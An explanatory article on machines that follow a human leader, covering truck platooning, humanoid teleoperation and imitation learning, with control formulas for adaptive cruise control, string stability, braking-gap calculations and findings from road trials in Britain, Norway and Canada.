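# Machines that follow a human leader in real time: when it keeps them safe and when it does not

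## What it means for a machine to follow a person in real time

Some automated machines base their behaviour on what a person is doing at that moment. The person is the leader and the machine is the follower. In truck platooning, the best-known case, a person drives one truck and a second truck steers, accelerates and brakes by itself to stay behind it. Robots that copy an operator's movements work on a related principle, as do some learning programs that hand a decision back to a person when they are unsure. Engineers often present following as a safe compromise between a human driver and full automation. Its safety depends on how closely the follower's circumstances resemble the leader's and how well the machine copies the leader.

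In April 2025, two linked trucks were carrying freight on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis. *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* (Lockridge, 2025) describes how an electronic link lets the driver in front set the speed and direction of both trucks, and how the rear truck steers, accelerates and brakes itself along the leader's path for parts of the trip. Cameras and other sensors on the rear truck make it slow down or stop if another vehicle moves between the two. Each cab has a professional driver who has had 260 hours of training and can switch the system off.

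The defence company Kratos supplied the technology, which it had first developed for the US military. In June 2026 it sent a similar pair, a human-driven truck leading an automated one, from Charlotte, North Carolina, to a naval base at San Diego with racing equipment aboard (Kratos, 2026). The trade news site Trucking Dive put the planned round trip at about 6,000 miles over two weeks. Kratos's photo caption calls this "unmanned" platooning, although a safety driver rode in the second truck. Neither source gives the number of times that driver took over. The trip is therefore good evidence that such a pair can cover the distance, but only weak evidence of how the second truck would have performed without a safety driver.

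### Tracking, mirroring and asking

A platoon follower tracks where the leader goes. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024) defines an automated truck platoon as two or more trucks that use connected and automated technology to follow each other closely. *M-PAK Leader/Follower System*, Kratos' product page for a military convoy kit, describes a very simple version. The lead vehicle transmits its velocity, heading and position twice a second in a small data packet called an eCrumb, short for "electronic breadcrumb". Each of up to four followers drives to the place where the leader sent the packet and does what the leader did there. At the system's top speed of 60 miles per hour, a vehicle covers about 13 metres between packets, so the follower has to fill in the path between them. Every follower aims for the leader's path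 rather than that of the vehicle directly ahead, which should keep a wobble in the second truck from passing to the third.

A mirroring robot copies what the leader does. *HumanPlus* (2024) calls this "shadowing". A single camera films an operator standing near a humanoid robot, software estimates the pose of the operator's body and hands, and the robot matches it. *Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers, which record 24 body joints, 26 points on each hand and the direction of the head. The robot's camera turns with the operator's head and sends its picture to the headset.

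A robot that copied its operator's posture exactly would soon fall over, because its limbs differ from a person's in length and weight. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a controller in simulation that converts the operator's posture, 50 times a second, into joint positions the robot can hold while staying upright. Mirroring does not require machine learning, though. In *Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation of a Humanoid Robot Using IMU-Based Motion Capture*, Durrani and Khan (2026) used a system with no learned components to make a humanoid walk, sit, turn and bow along with a person in a sensor suit.

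A robot can copy an operator's movements without tracking the operator's position. If it copies only the joint angles, each step comes out slightly different, and because nothing measures the accumulated error, the robot drifts from where the operator's steps would have put it. In *CLOT*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed this drift by measuring the robot's position in the room with motion-capture cameras and feeding it back to the controller, so their robot both copies movements and tracks position.

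An imitator that can ask a person for help acts by itself most of the time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns several competing models of how a person behaves. The program tends to take an action when the plausible models agree on it, and when they disagree it is likely to make a query, letting the person choose the next action. The paper proves, under stated assumptions, that queries become rare with time. For example, a program that answers clients' emails for a sales representative would write the routine replies alone and pass unusual requests to the representative, whose answers would then improve the models. In learning theory, the representative is the demonstrator, the person whose actions a system copies. In a platoon, the demonstrator is the leader.

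These arrangements differ importantly in timing. A tracking truck repeats the leader's action at the same place a moment later, while a mirroring robot repeats it in a different place at nearly the same moment. An asking imitator does what the person would probably have done, possibly in a situation the person has never faced.

### Recordings, remote control and driverless trucks

Wu and colleagues also trained two policies to run the robot without a human leader, using recordings of 96 successful demonstrations in which it placed a bottle by mirroring an operator. One policy succeeded in 90% of its attempts and the other in 95%.

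A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. A state is the situation at one moment as the system represents it. For a truck, the state might consist of its own speed, the leader's speed and the distance between them, and a crude policy would be "brake whenever the distance is under 15 metres". Learning a policy by predicting the demonstrator's actions from recorded examples is called behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct outputs.

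A recording ends, so it cannot show a machine how to respond to what happens afterward. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane leaves no examples of getting back from the edge. If a cloned policy lets the car wander to the edge, it has no relevant example to follow, and one small mistake can lead to a larger one. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training examples and those the system meets when it acts. Cohen and colleagues warn that the situations it meets may eventually bear no resemblance to those in the examples. The success rates of 90% and 95% were measured on the same bottle task that the recordings show, so they are weak evidence of how well the policies would work elsewhere.

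One advantage of following a person is that the leader responds to current conditions. If the road is icy, the lead driver slows down and the truck behind slows down too, even if it was never trained on icy roads.

Plain remote control differs from following in what the person watches. A remote driver watches the vehicle's surroundings and brakes for whatever is in front of it. The lead driver of a platoon watches the road ahead of the first truck and may hardly see the second. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the familiar "levels" of automation, states that "remote driving is not driving automation". Mirroring is close to remote control. The operator in Wu and colleagues' system sees the robot's surroundings through its camera and chooses every movement, and roboticists call the method teleoperation. It still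 counts as following because the machine reproduces the person's own movement, but most of its safety comes from the operator watching the robot's surroundings, as in remote control.

Independently automated vehicles do not follow a leader. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* that Aurora began regular freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with no human operator in the truck, and had passed 100,000 driverless miles before it opened a second Texas route. Much of the industry has preferred independent automation to platooning. Daimler and Volvo's North American truck business gave up their platooning projects, the platooning firm Peloton closed in 2021, and its rival Locomation sold its trucking business in 2023, as Lockridge reports.

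Two of the SAE levels matter for followers. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed while a human driver watches the road and corrects the system when needed. The standard's example is a parking feature that works only while the driver, standing outside, holds a button on the key fob and looks out for dogs. At Level 4, the system does the entire driving task within set conditions, including bringing the vehicle to safety when something fails, and nobody needs to be ready to take over. An example is a car that parks itself with no one supervising.

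SAE International assigns a truck follower's automation level by the manufacturer's design intent, not by whether someone is in the cab, so a Level 4 design stays at Level 4 during tests with a driver aboard. A rear truck whose driver must watch the road is at Level 2, while a truck with much the same hardware, built to run with no one aboard on certain highways, would be at Level 4. Under the SAE standard, a system that depends on communication with outside entities is "cooperative rather than autonomous". That includes a follower that needs a radio signal from its leader, although Kratos uses the word "autonomous".

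### Why following looks safe

If a person has just driven a stretch of road at a certain speed and come through unharmed, a machine that does the same thing in the same place should come through too. Kratos makes this argument bluntly on its convoy page, saying that the followers need no information about their surroundings "or even about their own physics of motion". They repeat the leader's action at each crumb, and the company says this is how the driver in front assures the safe operation of every vehicle.

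The lead truck tests the road for the trucks behind it. If it has crossed a bridge, the bridge was open and bore the weight of a truck, evidence that a driverless truck travelling alone does not have. The human leader also contributes judgement. Steve Boyd, then Peloton's chief executive, argued in a Purdue University webinar reported by the trade magazine FleetOwner that a human in the front truck can deal with construction zones, erratic drivers and changes of weather that are much harder for a lone driverless truck. Lu and colleagues extend the point to snow-covered and remote roads, where lane markings disappear but an experienced driver can still read the drift of the snow.

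Boyd had a product to sell, and Lu and colleagues offer an argument but no trial. Their own crash data also complicate the argument. They collected 53 major truck accidents in North America between 2021 and 2026 and attributed 31 of them mainly to the truck driver, for reasons such as fatigue, speeding and running stop signs. A machine that follows a human driver gets the driver's mistakes as well as their judgement. Crash data cannot show whether the mistakes outweigh the judgement, because accidents that good drivers avoid are not reported.

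Even if the leader makes no mistakes, the argument depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that the follower is in the same situation as the leader. But a traffic light can change or a car can pull in within a few seconds, and the second truck may carry a heavier load and need more road to stop. Manufacturers of highway platoons do not rely on this assumption. The Ohio follower has its own sensors, and Peloton always put the truck with the better brakes at the back. Another vehicle cut in between the trucks of Peloton's customers once every 620 miles on average. At that rate, a trip as long as the one Kratos planned in 2026 would include about ten cut-ins. Road trials have also found other differences between the two trucks' circumstances.

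The argument also assumes that the copy is accurate. Crumbs 13 metres apart leave room for error between them, and the humanoids that copied only joint angles drifted away from their operators. A poor copy also undermines the other assumption, because a truck half a metre to the side of the leader's path is on ground the leader never tested, where an action that was right for the leader may be wrong. In learned followers, small errors can compound in this way.

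All this applies best to tracking. When a robot copies an operator who raises an arm in an open room, the operator has shown only that the room had space for that arm. The robot may be standing under a shelf, so its safety depends on the operator seeing the shelf. An imitator that asks for help when its learned models disagree may do something nobody has done before, so its safety depends on those models being right whenever they agree.

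### Engineered followers and learned ones

Most platoon followers use a control rule that engineers wrote by hand, not one learned from data. The follower measures the gap, compares it with the desired gap, and accelerates or brakes to reduce the difference. Peloton and Purdue University tested functions of this kind, including constant-gap and variable-gap controllers and coordinated gear changes. Locomation was an exception. SAE International's *Platooning* (2021) describes its rear truck as AI-controlled, with its own perception of the road in addition to the radio link.

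Trials of engineered followers are still relevant to learned agents, because the first assumption is about the road, not how the follower got its rule. A follower that perfectly copies the leader's driving will hit a car that has cut in between them, whether a programmer wrote the rule or a neural network learned it. Engineered platoons are in one respect a cleaner test because they already copy precisely. When they fail, the cause is probably a difference between the leader's circumstances and the follower's, which a learned follower would also face.

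A gap controller applies one known formula to every gap, so engineers can calculate in advance how an error will grow or shrink. A learned policy is dependable only near the situations it was trained on, and its designers often cannot say where those end. A million uneventful miles with a gap controller would therefore be poor evidence that a learned follower copies accurately. The theory of behaviour cloning is likewise a poor guide to platoon controllers, because it describes systems that no longer observe the demonstrator, whereas a platoon controller continually measures its distance from the leader and corrects it. Wu and colleagues' humanoid falls between the two, because it has learned to balance but a person decides what it does.

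## How a follower keeps its distance and how disturbances grow down a line

A platoon follower's gap controller measures and corrects the gap many times a second. But a small change in the lead driver's speed can still grow as it passes back through the vehicles behind, and it does grow in most of the commercial systems that researchers have tested on the road.

### The control loop

Radar on the front of the follower measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how quickly that distance is changing. Adaptive cruise control, found in many ordinary cars, uses these measurements and the car's own speed to keep its distance. Platoons usually add a radio. *Heavy Truck Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bevly, Murray and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-truck system in which the rear driver still steers. Radar measures the gap, a short-range radio carries data from the other truck with little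 delay, and satellite positioning shows whether a message comes from a truck in the same lane.

Radio lets the follower react sooner than radar does, because radar can detect braking only after the vehicle ahead has begun to slow, whereas a radio message can carry the brake command itself. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), the car in front transmitted its speed, its actual acceleration and the acceleration its driver had just demanded.

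The follower's computer combines feedback and feedforward. Feedback corrects an existing error, so if the gap is two metres too short, the follower brakes a little. Feedforward uses radio messages to act before an error appears, so if the truck ahead signals that it is about to brake at 2 m/s², the follower does the same. In *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment*, Lu, Shladover and colleagues (2022) fitted Volvo trucks with both adaptive cruise control and the radio-linked version, called cooperative adaptive cruise control. The two systems have the same feedback structure and differ only in the feedforward.

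The command then goes to the engine and brakes, which respond late. In Massow and colleagues' diesel test car, the brakes began to act after 0.2 seconds and needed roughly another 0.1 seconds to take hold. Their controller ran the loop 20 times a second, so a car at 80 km/h would travel 1.1 metres between calculations.

### Constant distance or constant time

The follower needs a target to compare the measured gap with. The simplest rule is a constant distance:

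target gap = r

Most systems use a constant time gap instead:

target gap = r + h × v

Here r is the distance the vehicles keep at a standstill, v is the follower's speed, and h is the time gap in seconds, excluding the standstill distance. With r = 5 metres and h = 1.1 seconds, the target distance is about 29 metres at 80 km/h and 17 metres at 40 km/h. Engineers keep returning to a constant distance because it fits more vehicles on the road and keeps trucks close enough at speed to save fuel.

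A rule for the gap does not yet say how hard to brake. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximated the secret code of commercial systems with this formula:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − r − h × v) + k₂ × (speed of vehicle ahead − v)

The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. For a full-size sedan at its shortest following setting, the values that best fitted the measurements were r = 8.0 metres, h = 0.82 seconds, k₁ = 0.052 and k₂ = 0.338. At 50 mph, the sedan's target gap is about 26 metres. If the gap is 5 metres too short, the formula gives only 0.26 m/s² of braking, which a passenger would hardly feel. If the car ahead is 6 mph slower, it gives 0.9 m/s². The sedan responds mostly to differences in speed, with a delay of almost a second.

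### When a disturbance grows

Suppose that the lead vehicle's speed swings gently between 79 and 81 km/h. The follower's speed will swing in the same rhythm, by a larger or smaller amount. Dividing the size of the follower's swing by the size of the swing ahead gives a ratio, and a platoon is string stable if that ratio never exceeds 1, however slow or fast the swing:

(follower's speed swing) / (speed swing of the vehicle ahead) ≤ 1 at every frequency

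The condition must hold at every frequency because a real slowdown mixes slow and fast swings, and the line magnifies any swing whose ratio is above 1. A string-unstable system can still damp some disturbances, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found for a 2015 electric car in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*.

Small excesses compound. If each vehicle magnifies a swing by 10%, the tenth follower's swing is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 times the leader's, so a dip of 5 km/h at the front becomes one of 13 km/h. After twenty followers the factor is 6.7. (This growth runs from vehicle to vehicle, whereas a learned follower's errors can grow over time within one machine.)

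For the formula above, leaving out the delay, the whole question comes down to one inequality:

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

Under a constant-distance rule, no choice of gains can make the line string stable, at least for vehicles that rely on their own sensors. This follows from a general condition in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025). A constant-distance rule has h = 0, which makes the left side of that condition zero.

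When the vehicle ahead slows down, the follower reacts late and the gap shrinks. If the follower has to restore the same distance, it must drive slower than the vehicle ahead for a while, and the next follower must slow down even more. Under a constant-time rule, the target gap shrinks with speed. A follower with a 1.1-second gap that slows from 80 to 70 km/h needs 3 metres less than before, so it doesn't have to recover all the distance it lost.

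### Measurements on cars people can buy

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. Each car followed a lead car that ran through set speed patterns, such as dips of 6 to 20 mph lasting five seconds. The researchers then fitted their formula, with a delay added, to each model at its shortest and longest following settings. The fitted time gaps ranged from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds and the delays from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. All 14 fits were string unstable.

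The cars would fail the stability condition even without delays, because their gains are too weak for their time gaps. With the fitted values, the left side of the delay-free inequality is between 0.3 and 0.9, but it needs to be at least 2. With the gains of its shortest setting, the sedan would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition. Its longest setting has a time gap of 2.05 seconds, but much weaker gains cancel most of the benefit. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which would be expected to lead to low gains.

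A fitted formula only approximates the real software, so Gunter and colleagues also tested seven of the sedans in a line behind a lead car, all seven with adaptive cruise control on at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each sedan braked harder than the one in front, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its system switched off and handed control to the driver. The drop in speed grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, or about 23% per car. In a simulation with the fitted formula, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so the formula underestimated the growth.

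Later tests mostly agree. Korbmacher and colleagues' review covers a Swedish experiment in which five cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, and a ten-car Hungarian one that again found string instability. On public roads, seven cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring drove almost 500 km as a platoon, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. Findings differ on long time gaps. An analysis of OpenACC, a public database of such experiments, found that long gaps promoted stability, while Gunter and colleagues found every car unstable even at its longest setting. But in their simulations of the sedan, the disturbance grew much more slowly at that setting, so both results favour a longer gap. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* that at short gaps, current cars may fail even a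 weaker requirement than string stability.

Electric cars may do better, since their motors respond faster and can slow the car smoothly by recovering energy. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used about 40 hours of OpenACC recordings to compare electric and combustion cars under adaptive cruise control. The electric cars kept shorter gaps and steadier speeds, and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. But the data contain 269 electric followers and only 57 with combustion engines. The researchers also split each platoon into pairs of neighbouring cars, so the safety result is weak evidence of whether a dip in speed would grow through a line of ten.

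*Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three electric cars following a lead car on a Georgia highway. In one-pedal mode, lifting off the accelerator also brakes the car. With adaptive cruise control on, this mode narrowed the spread of speeds and gaps but left the response delay about the same. The researchers had to discard one of their two comparisons at the shortest gap because a car was probably on the wrong setting or had inaccurate position data. This loss matters because instability is worst at short gaps.

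Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that human drivers damp disturbances better than adaptive cruise control does. In their experiment, 25 people drove in a line at an average of about 39 km/h, and small disturbances died out. The researchers suggest that drivers leave disproportionately more space above a certain speed, which absorbs a slowdown. Stop-and-go waves appeared in their automated line, but that line was a simulation based on Gunter and colleagues' work, because no large recording of real cars under adaptive cruise control exists. In other experiments that Korbmacher and colleagues review, human drivers did amplify disturbances, including one in which 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam with no obstacle. The evidence that people do not amplify disturbances is much weaker than the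 strong evidence that these commercial systems do.

Engineers can also train a controller to damp disturbances. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2023 trial with 100 vehicles in which a learned controller reduced stop-and-go waves. Researchers can measure the ratio for a learned follower too.

### What radio adds, and what delay takes away

The best evidence that radio helps comes from a 2014 experiment reviewed by Korbmacher and colleagues, in which the same four cars were string unstable on their own sensors but string stable with the radio on. Radio also allows shorter gaps. Lu, Shladover and colleagues list gap settings for their trucks of 1.1 to 1.9 seconds without radio and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds with it. They had tried much shorter gaps on a closed track, but judged 0.6 seconds the shortest prudent gap among other traffic.

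Radio messages still take time to arrive, so when the vehicle ahead speeds up, the follower starts to respond slightly late, after the gap has opened. A follower that must keep a constant distance then has to accelerate harder than the vehicle ahead to catch up. Massow and colleagues measured this overshoot with two cars at a former Berlin airport, starting from a standstill 2.95 metres apart. Their most precise controller commanded a peak acceleration 7.6% above the lead car's. A version with a 0.05-second time gap cut the overshoot to 3.1%. With a different lead car that pulled away more sharply, the overshoots rose to between 10% and 16%, and the most precise controller had the smallest.

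These percentages compound from car to car, as the speed swings do. If the leader accelerates at 2 m/s² and no car may exceed 3.3 m/s², Massow and colleagues estimate that the precise controller could serve a platoon of 7 cars and the looser one a platoon of 17. They extrapolated from a single follower, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. It makes sense that the looser controller could serve more cars, though, because a controller that holds the gap more tightly usually passes on more of the disturbance.

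The delay a follower can tolerate depends on its time gap. One bound that Massow and colleagues quote requires the time gap h to be at least the vehicle's response lag plus the radio delay. With a lag of 0.2 seconds and a radio delay of 0.05 seconds, that is 0.25 seconds, or 5.6 metres at 80 km/h. It is also the shortest string-stable time gap that they know of from an experiment with real vehicles. In simulations, disturbances grow down the line when the margin is too small. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports this growth at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not above about 0.4 seconds. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) finds that a platoon starts to oscillate as engine and brake delays increase if its controller does not allow for them. *Joint Communication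 and Control for Wireless Autonomous Vehicular Platoon Systems* (2018) derives a maximum radio delay, beyond which its guarantee of string stability no longer holds.

A lost message acts as extra delay. At 25 messages a second, each loss leaves the follower relying on information that is 0.04 seconds older. If the messages stop altogether, the follower has only its own sensors and needs a longer gap. For Lu, Shladover and colleagues' trucks at 80 km/h, the shortest settings correspond to about 13 metres with radio and 24 metres without, so a truck that loses its radio link at 13 metres is about 11 metres too close.

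Message losses also affect which vehicles a follower should receive messages from. Constant-distance platoons can be string stable if every vehicle receives messages from the leader as well as from the vehicle ahead. Massow and colleagues decided against this, partly because messages from the leader are more likely to be lost when several vehicles in between are also transmitting. They instead accepted some amplification of disturbances and limited the length of the platoon.

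### The leader stops safely and the follower does not

With only two trucks, as in the Ohio and Kratos convoys, string stability matters less because a disturbance passes through only one follower, but the trucks can still crash. Massow and colleagues point out that string stability and freedom from collisions are distinct properties, and that differences in brakes and tyre grip set the real limit on how close vehicles can drive.

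Take two trucks travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, with a gap of 9 metres. That is a time gap of 0.4 seconds. The leader brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The follower starts to brake a moment later, and less hard. The part of the gap that the follower uses up is the difference between the two stopping distances:

gap used = v × delay + v²/(2 × follower's braking) − v²/(2 × leader's braking)

The leader needs 41.2 metres to stop. If the follower reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5.5 m/s², it travels 2.2 metres before braking and 44.9 metres while braking, 47.1 metres in all. It has used 6 metres of the gap and stops 3 metres behind the leader. Small changes to the follower are enough to undo this:

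| Follower's delay | Follower's braking | Gap needed | Result with a 9 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5.5 m/s² | 6.0 m | Stops 3 m behind the leader |
| 0.1 s | 5.0 m/s² | 10.5 m | Hits the stationary leader at about 14 km/h |
| 1 s | 5.5 m/s² | 26.0 m | Hits the leader while both are moving |
| 1 s | 6.0 m/s² | 22.2 m | Hits the leader despite equal brakes |

The leader makes the same stop in every row, always safely. Whether the follower also stops safely depends on the delay and on the follower's brakes, load and tyres, none of which the lead driver can feel through the pedal.

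The two causes of a crash, delay and weaker brakes, need different remedies. At this speed, each tenth of a second of delay uses up 2.2 metres of the gap, and a good radio link removes most of the delay. A follower that could brake at only 5 m/s² would still need 8.2 metres, nearly the whole gap, even if it braked "with no reaction time", as described in SIP-adus' *Truck Platooning*, a page on the Japanese trials. The distance needed to make up for weaker brakes grows with the square of the speed, so a time gap that is long enough at 40 km/h may be too short at 80. At 80 km/h, the 0.6-second minimum that Lu, Shladover and colleagues recommend would prevent a crash for the follower in the second row of the table, with almost 3 metres to spare, but not for one that could brake at only 4.5 m/s².

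Their trucks also coordinate their braking. When one truck brakes, the truck behind automatically brakes at least a little harder, so the gaps widen as the platoon slows. In tests with three 22-tonne trucks on a former NASA airfield, the gaps never shrank and grew by no more than 3 metres. But the commanded braking never exceeded 3.5 m/s², with engine braking on top in some runs. At that level every truck probably had braking power to spare, whereas the rear truck may have none in an emergency stop. The researchers never track-tested coordinated emergency braking on the four newer trucks meant for a year of freight runs, according to Caltrans' *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023). On those trucks, any use of the main brakes switched off automatic engine control until the driver turned it back on. After a year of failed attempts to fix this, the Federal Highway Administration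 stopped the project.

A platoon could instead limit the leader's braking to what the weakest follower can match. In the example, if both trucks brake at 5 m/s² and the delay is 0.1 seconds, the follower uses only 2.2 metres of the gap. But the leader needs 8.2 more metres to stop, so it may hit whatever its driver braked to avoid.

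## What road trials found where the follower's road differed from the leader's

In the braking example, both trucks were on the same road and differed only in their delay and brakes. In real traffic, the road can also change after the leader passes and before the follower arrives, or the follower can lose sight of the leader. Trials in Britain, Norway, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands ran platoons among ordinary vehicles and measured some of these differences. Every follower had a driver aboard and kept its distance with an engineered controller, not a learned policy.

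### Junctions

Britain's HelmUK trial ran three trucks on the M5 and M6 motorways between Avonmouth, near Bristol, and Stafford. The trial covered over 12,000 miles in 58 days on the road, according to the *HelmUK final report* (2022) from National Highways, the government company that runs England's motorways. A driver steered each truck. The second and third trucks accelerated and braked automatically to stay 0.8 seconds behind the truck ahead, which is 19 metres at their cruising speed of 53 mph. In the main phase, platooning days alternated with days when the same trucks drove the same route one behind another without platooning, mostly on adaptive cruise control with a 1.6-second gap.

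The slip road may be empty when the lead truck passes the end of it. If each truck is about 16 metres long, the third truck gets there three seconds later, and by then a car may be trying to join the motorway. The car's driver finds three trucks and two short gaps, about 86 metres in all, beside the slip road. Neither the lead driver nor the followers have made a mistake. The car has so little room because the followers are copying the leader accurately.

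Before the trial, the HelmUK team assessed all 60 junctions on the round trip. They first calculated how much a merging vehicle might have to slow down for the platoon, and kept only the junctions where it would slow no more than in the worst case without platooning. This meant a junction needed at least 255 metres for merging, and 15 had that. The team then looked at sight lines, room to accelerate, complicated layouts, and whether a driver who failed to merge would have a hard shoulder to run onto. Six junctions remained, and the platoon had to split up before the other 54.

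The team decided against letting the drivers judge each junction as they came to it because, at most junctions, a driver would see an approaching car too late to open a safe gap. They also rejected briefly widening the gaps because the extra space would have been too small to remove the risk.

Each time the trucks split up, they used fuel to rejoin. To open the gaps, the second truck slowed by about 5 km/h and the third by about 8 km/h, and both then drove slightly faster than cruising speed to catch up. The trucks typically platooned for two to three minutes at a time, and needed 100 to 120 seconds of that to recover the fuel they had used to close up. National Highways' best estimate of the overall fuel saving, compared with adaptive cruise control, is 0.5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

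The raw saving for the whole route was higher, at 1.6%, but it is misleading. The trucks appeared to save 4.2% on the M6, where they platooned for 13.6% of the time, and 0.5% on the M5, where they platooned for 46.7%. If platooning had caused these savings, the M5 should have shown the larger one. Heavier traffic on the M6 on the days without platooning is the likelier explanation.

Without interruptions, the saving might have been about 4.1%. Freight operators told the HelmUK team that they would need a saving of at least 2% to invest. A company that wanted to profit from platooning would therefore have a reason to keep its trucks together at junctions where the team separated its own.

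National Highways concludes that platooning was at least as safe as adaptive cruise control, at half the time gap, if someone controls the risks at junctions. The trial had no crashes to compare, so the researchers used daily measurements of the time gap, hard braking, and the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. The trucks never followed closer than 0.8 seconds when platooning, but sometimes did on days without it. Only about half of the automatic emergency braking activations were clearly responses to a possible collision. The rest were harder to explain, and in two of them the truck braked hard enough to endanger vehicles behind.

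Video and traffic data showed no clear effect of the platoon on merging vehicles at the six approved junctions. But the team had picked these junctions because they looked safest, and even there at least two of the trucks were linked only about half the time on platooning days. The result is therefore some evidence that the selection method works, but hardly any evidence about the other 54 junctions, where the trucks split up because of the risk.

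The Dutch trial tested a different remedy on a motorway near Rotterdam. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) describes a roadside system that detected approaching platoons and sent instructions to a screen in the cab. Before two stretches where vehicles join and leave the motorway close together, it told the drivers to choose the longest time gap, which they had to set themselves. This gives the follower information about its own stretch of road that it cannot get from copying the leader, early enough to open a gap.

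Followers also see less of the road than the leader does. Before the British trial, researchers modelled the view from each cab and found that most drivers inside a platoon would be unable to see roadside signs showing temporary speed limits and lane closures. They would have to rely on the lead driver to obey the signs, and would be unlikely to notice if the lead driver missed one.

As with cut-ins, merging cars would be just as much of a problem for a learned follower, however accurately it copied the leader.

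### Bends and hills

Before HelmUK's road trials, its platooning system would not switch on at the Millbrook test track, because the constant sideways movement on the nearly circular high-speed circuit caused a radar error. The team moved to a track with a different shape. Motorways rarely curve that steadily, but many freight routes use other roads.

The Norwegian Public Roads Administration chose a hard route for its trial in autumn 2020. Three Scania trucks drove 380 km through the mountains and along the coast of northern Norway, mostly on two-way roads with a speed limit of 80 km/h. Log, Eitrheim and colleagues (2023), in *Operational and Infrastructure Readiness for Semi-Automated Truck Platoons on Rural Roads*, report that bends with a radius under 250 metres made up about a tenth of the distance, and that 6% of the route was steeper than 7%. A driver steered each truck, and the two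 followers used radar and a camera to stay about two to three seconds behind the truck ahead. The trucks had no radio link because the project had not obtained a permit to use one.

In the sharpest bends, the truck ahead moved out of the follower's field of view for a few seconds. The follower's system then treated the road as clear and accelerated towards its set speed, usually 80 or 85 km/h, in the same bend where the leader had slowed down. One driver said, "the trailer was gone, and it started speeding". When the truck ahead came back into view, it was much too close, and the follower braked hard.

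Drivers in the following trucks learned to work around this by moving a foot towards the brake before a sharp bend, switching the system off, or cutting the corner slightly to keep the truck ahead in view. One set his speed to 20 km/h at roundabouts so that a lost connection would do no harm. The lead driver also began to take the sharpest bends more slowly than they required, partly because the trucks were closer together at low speed and the second truck's sensors were less likely to lose the first. A lead driver can make this adjustment only if he knows about the problem.

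A radio link would probably have helped, since the leader could have sent its position to show that it was still there. Log and colleagues suggest this, as well as sensors that have a wider view or turn with the steering. They also point out that a shorter gap makes the follower less likely to lose track of the truck ahead, but makes the same burst of acceleration much more dangerous if it does.

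A learned follower that relies on forward-facing sensors would fail to detect its leader in the same bends. Its designers could train it to slow down when it no longer detects the leader, but only if the training examples included that situation. An engineer who knows about the fault can fix a gap controller by adding one rule.

On steep climbs, the trucks changed gear at different times. The lead driver could see the hill and often changed down by hand in good time. The followers mostly relied on their automatic gearboxes, fell behind, and then sped up to close the gap. On one climb, the third truck was in such an unsuitable gear that it had to change down twice in a row to avoid stalling, while the other two pulled away. At the top of a hill, the third truck's gearbox went into neutral to save fuel, and the truck lost speed and then had to accelerate downhill to catch up.

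Braking grew harsher from truck to truck, and all the participants described a "yo-yo" effect in the last one. This resembles the string instability that Gunter and colleagues measured in cars, but much of the movement was probably due to the last truck's lower weight, 27.5 tonnes against 41 for the others. The platoon's speed varied more than three times as much on a difficult stretch of road as on a wide, flat one.

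Some of this variation would have occurred without platooning, because any truck has to slow down for a hairpin. The trial had no comparison run with human drivers in full control, so the size of platooning's effect is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that the following trucks lost the leader in bends, because it happened repeatedly, the drivers described it in detail and its cause is clear.

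Gentler hills also disturbed a truck platoon in Canada, on the highway between Calgary and Edmonton. In *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season*, Jiang and Shahbakhti report an average error in the time gap of 0.55 seconds on flat road, 0.79 seconds downhill and 0.81 seconds uphill. Over five trips on a hilly section, the follower used an average of 10.7% more fuel per tonne of its weight than the leader. On a flat section it used 5.8% less. But the leader also used 8.3% more fuel than the follower when the trucks drove separately, so platooning may not have caused any of the saving on the flat section.

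### Cold, snow and load

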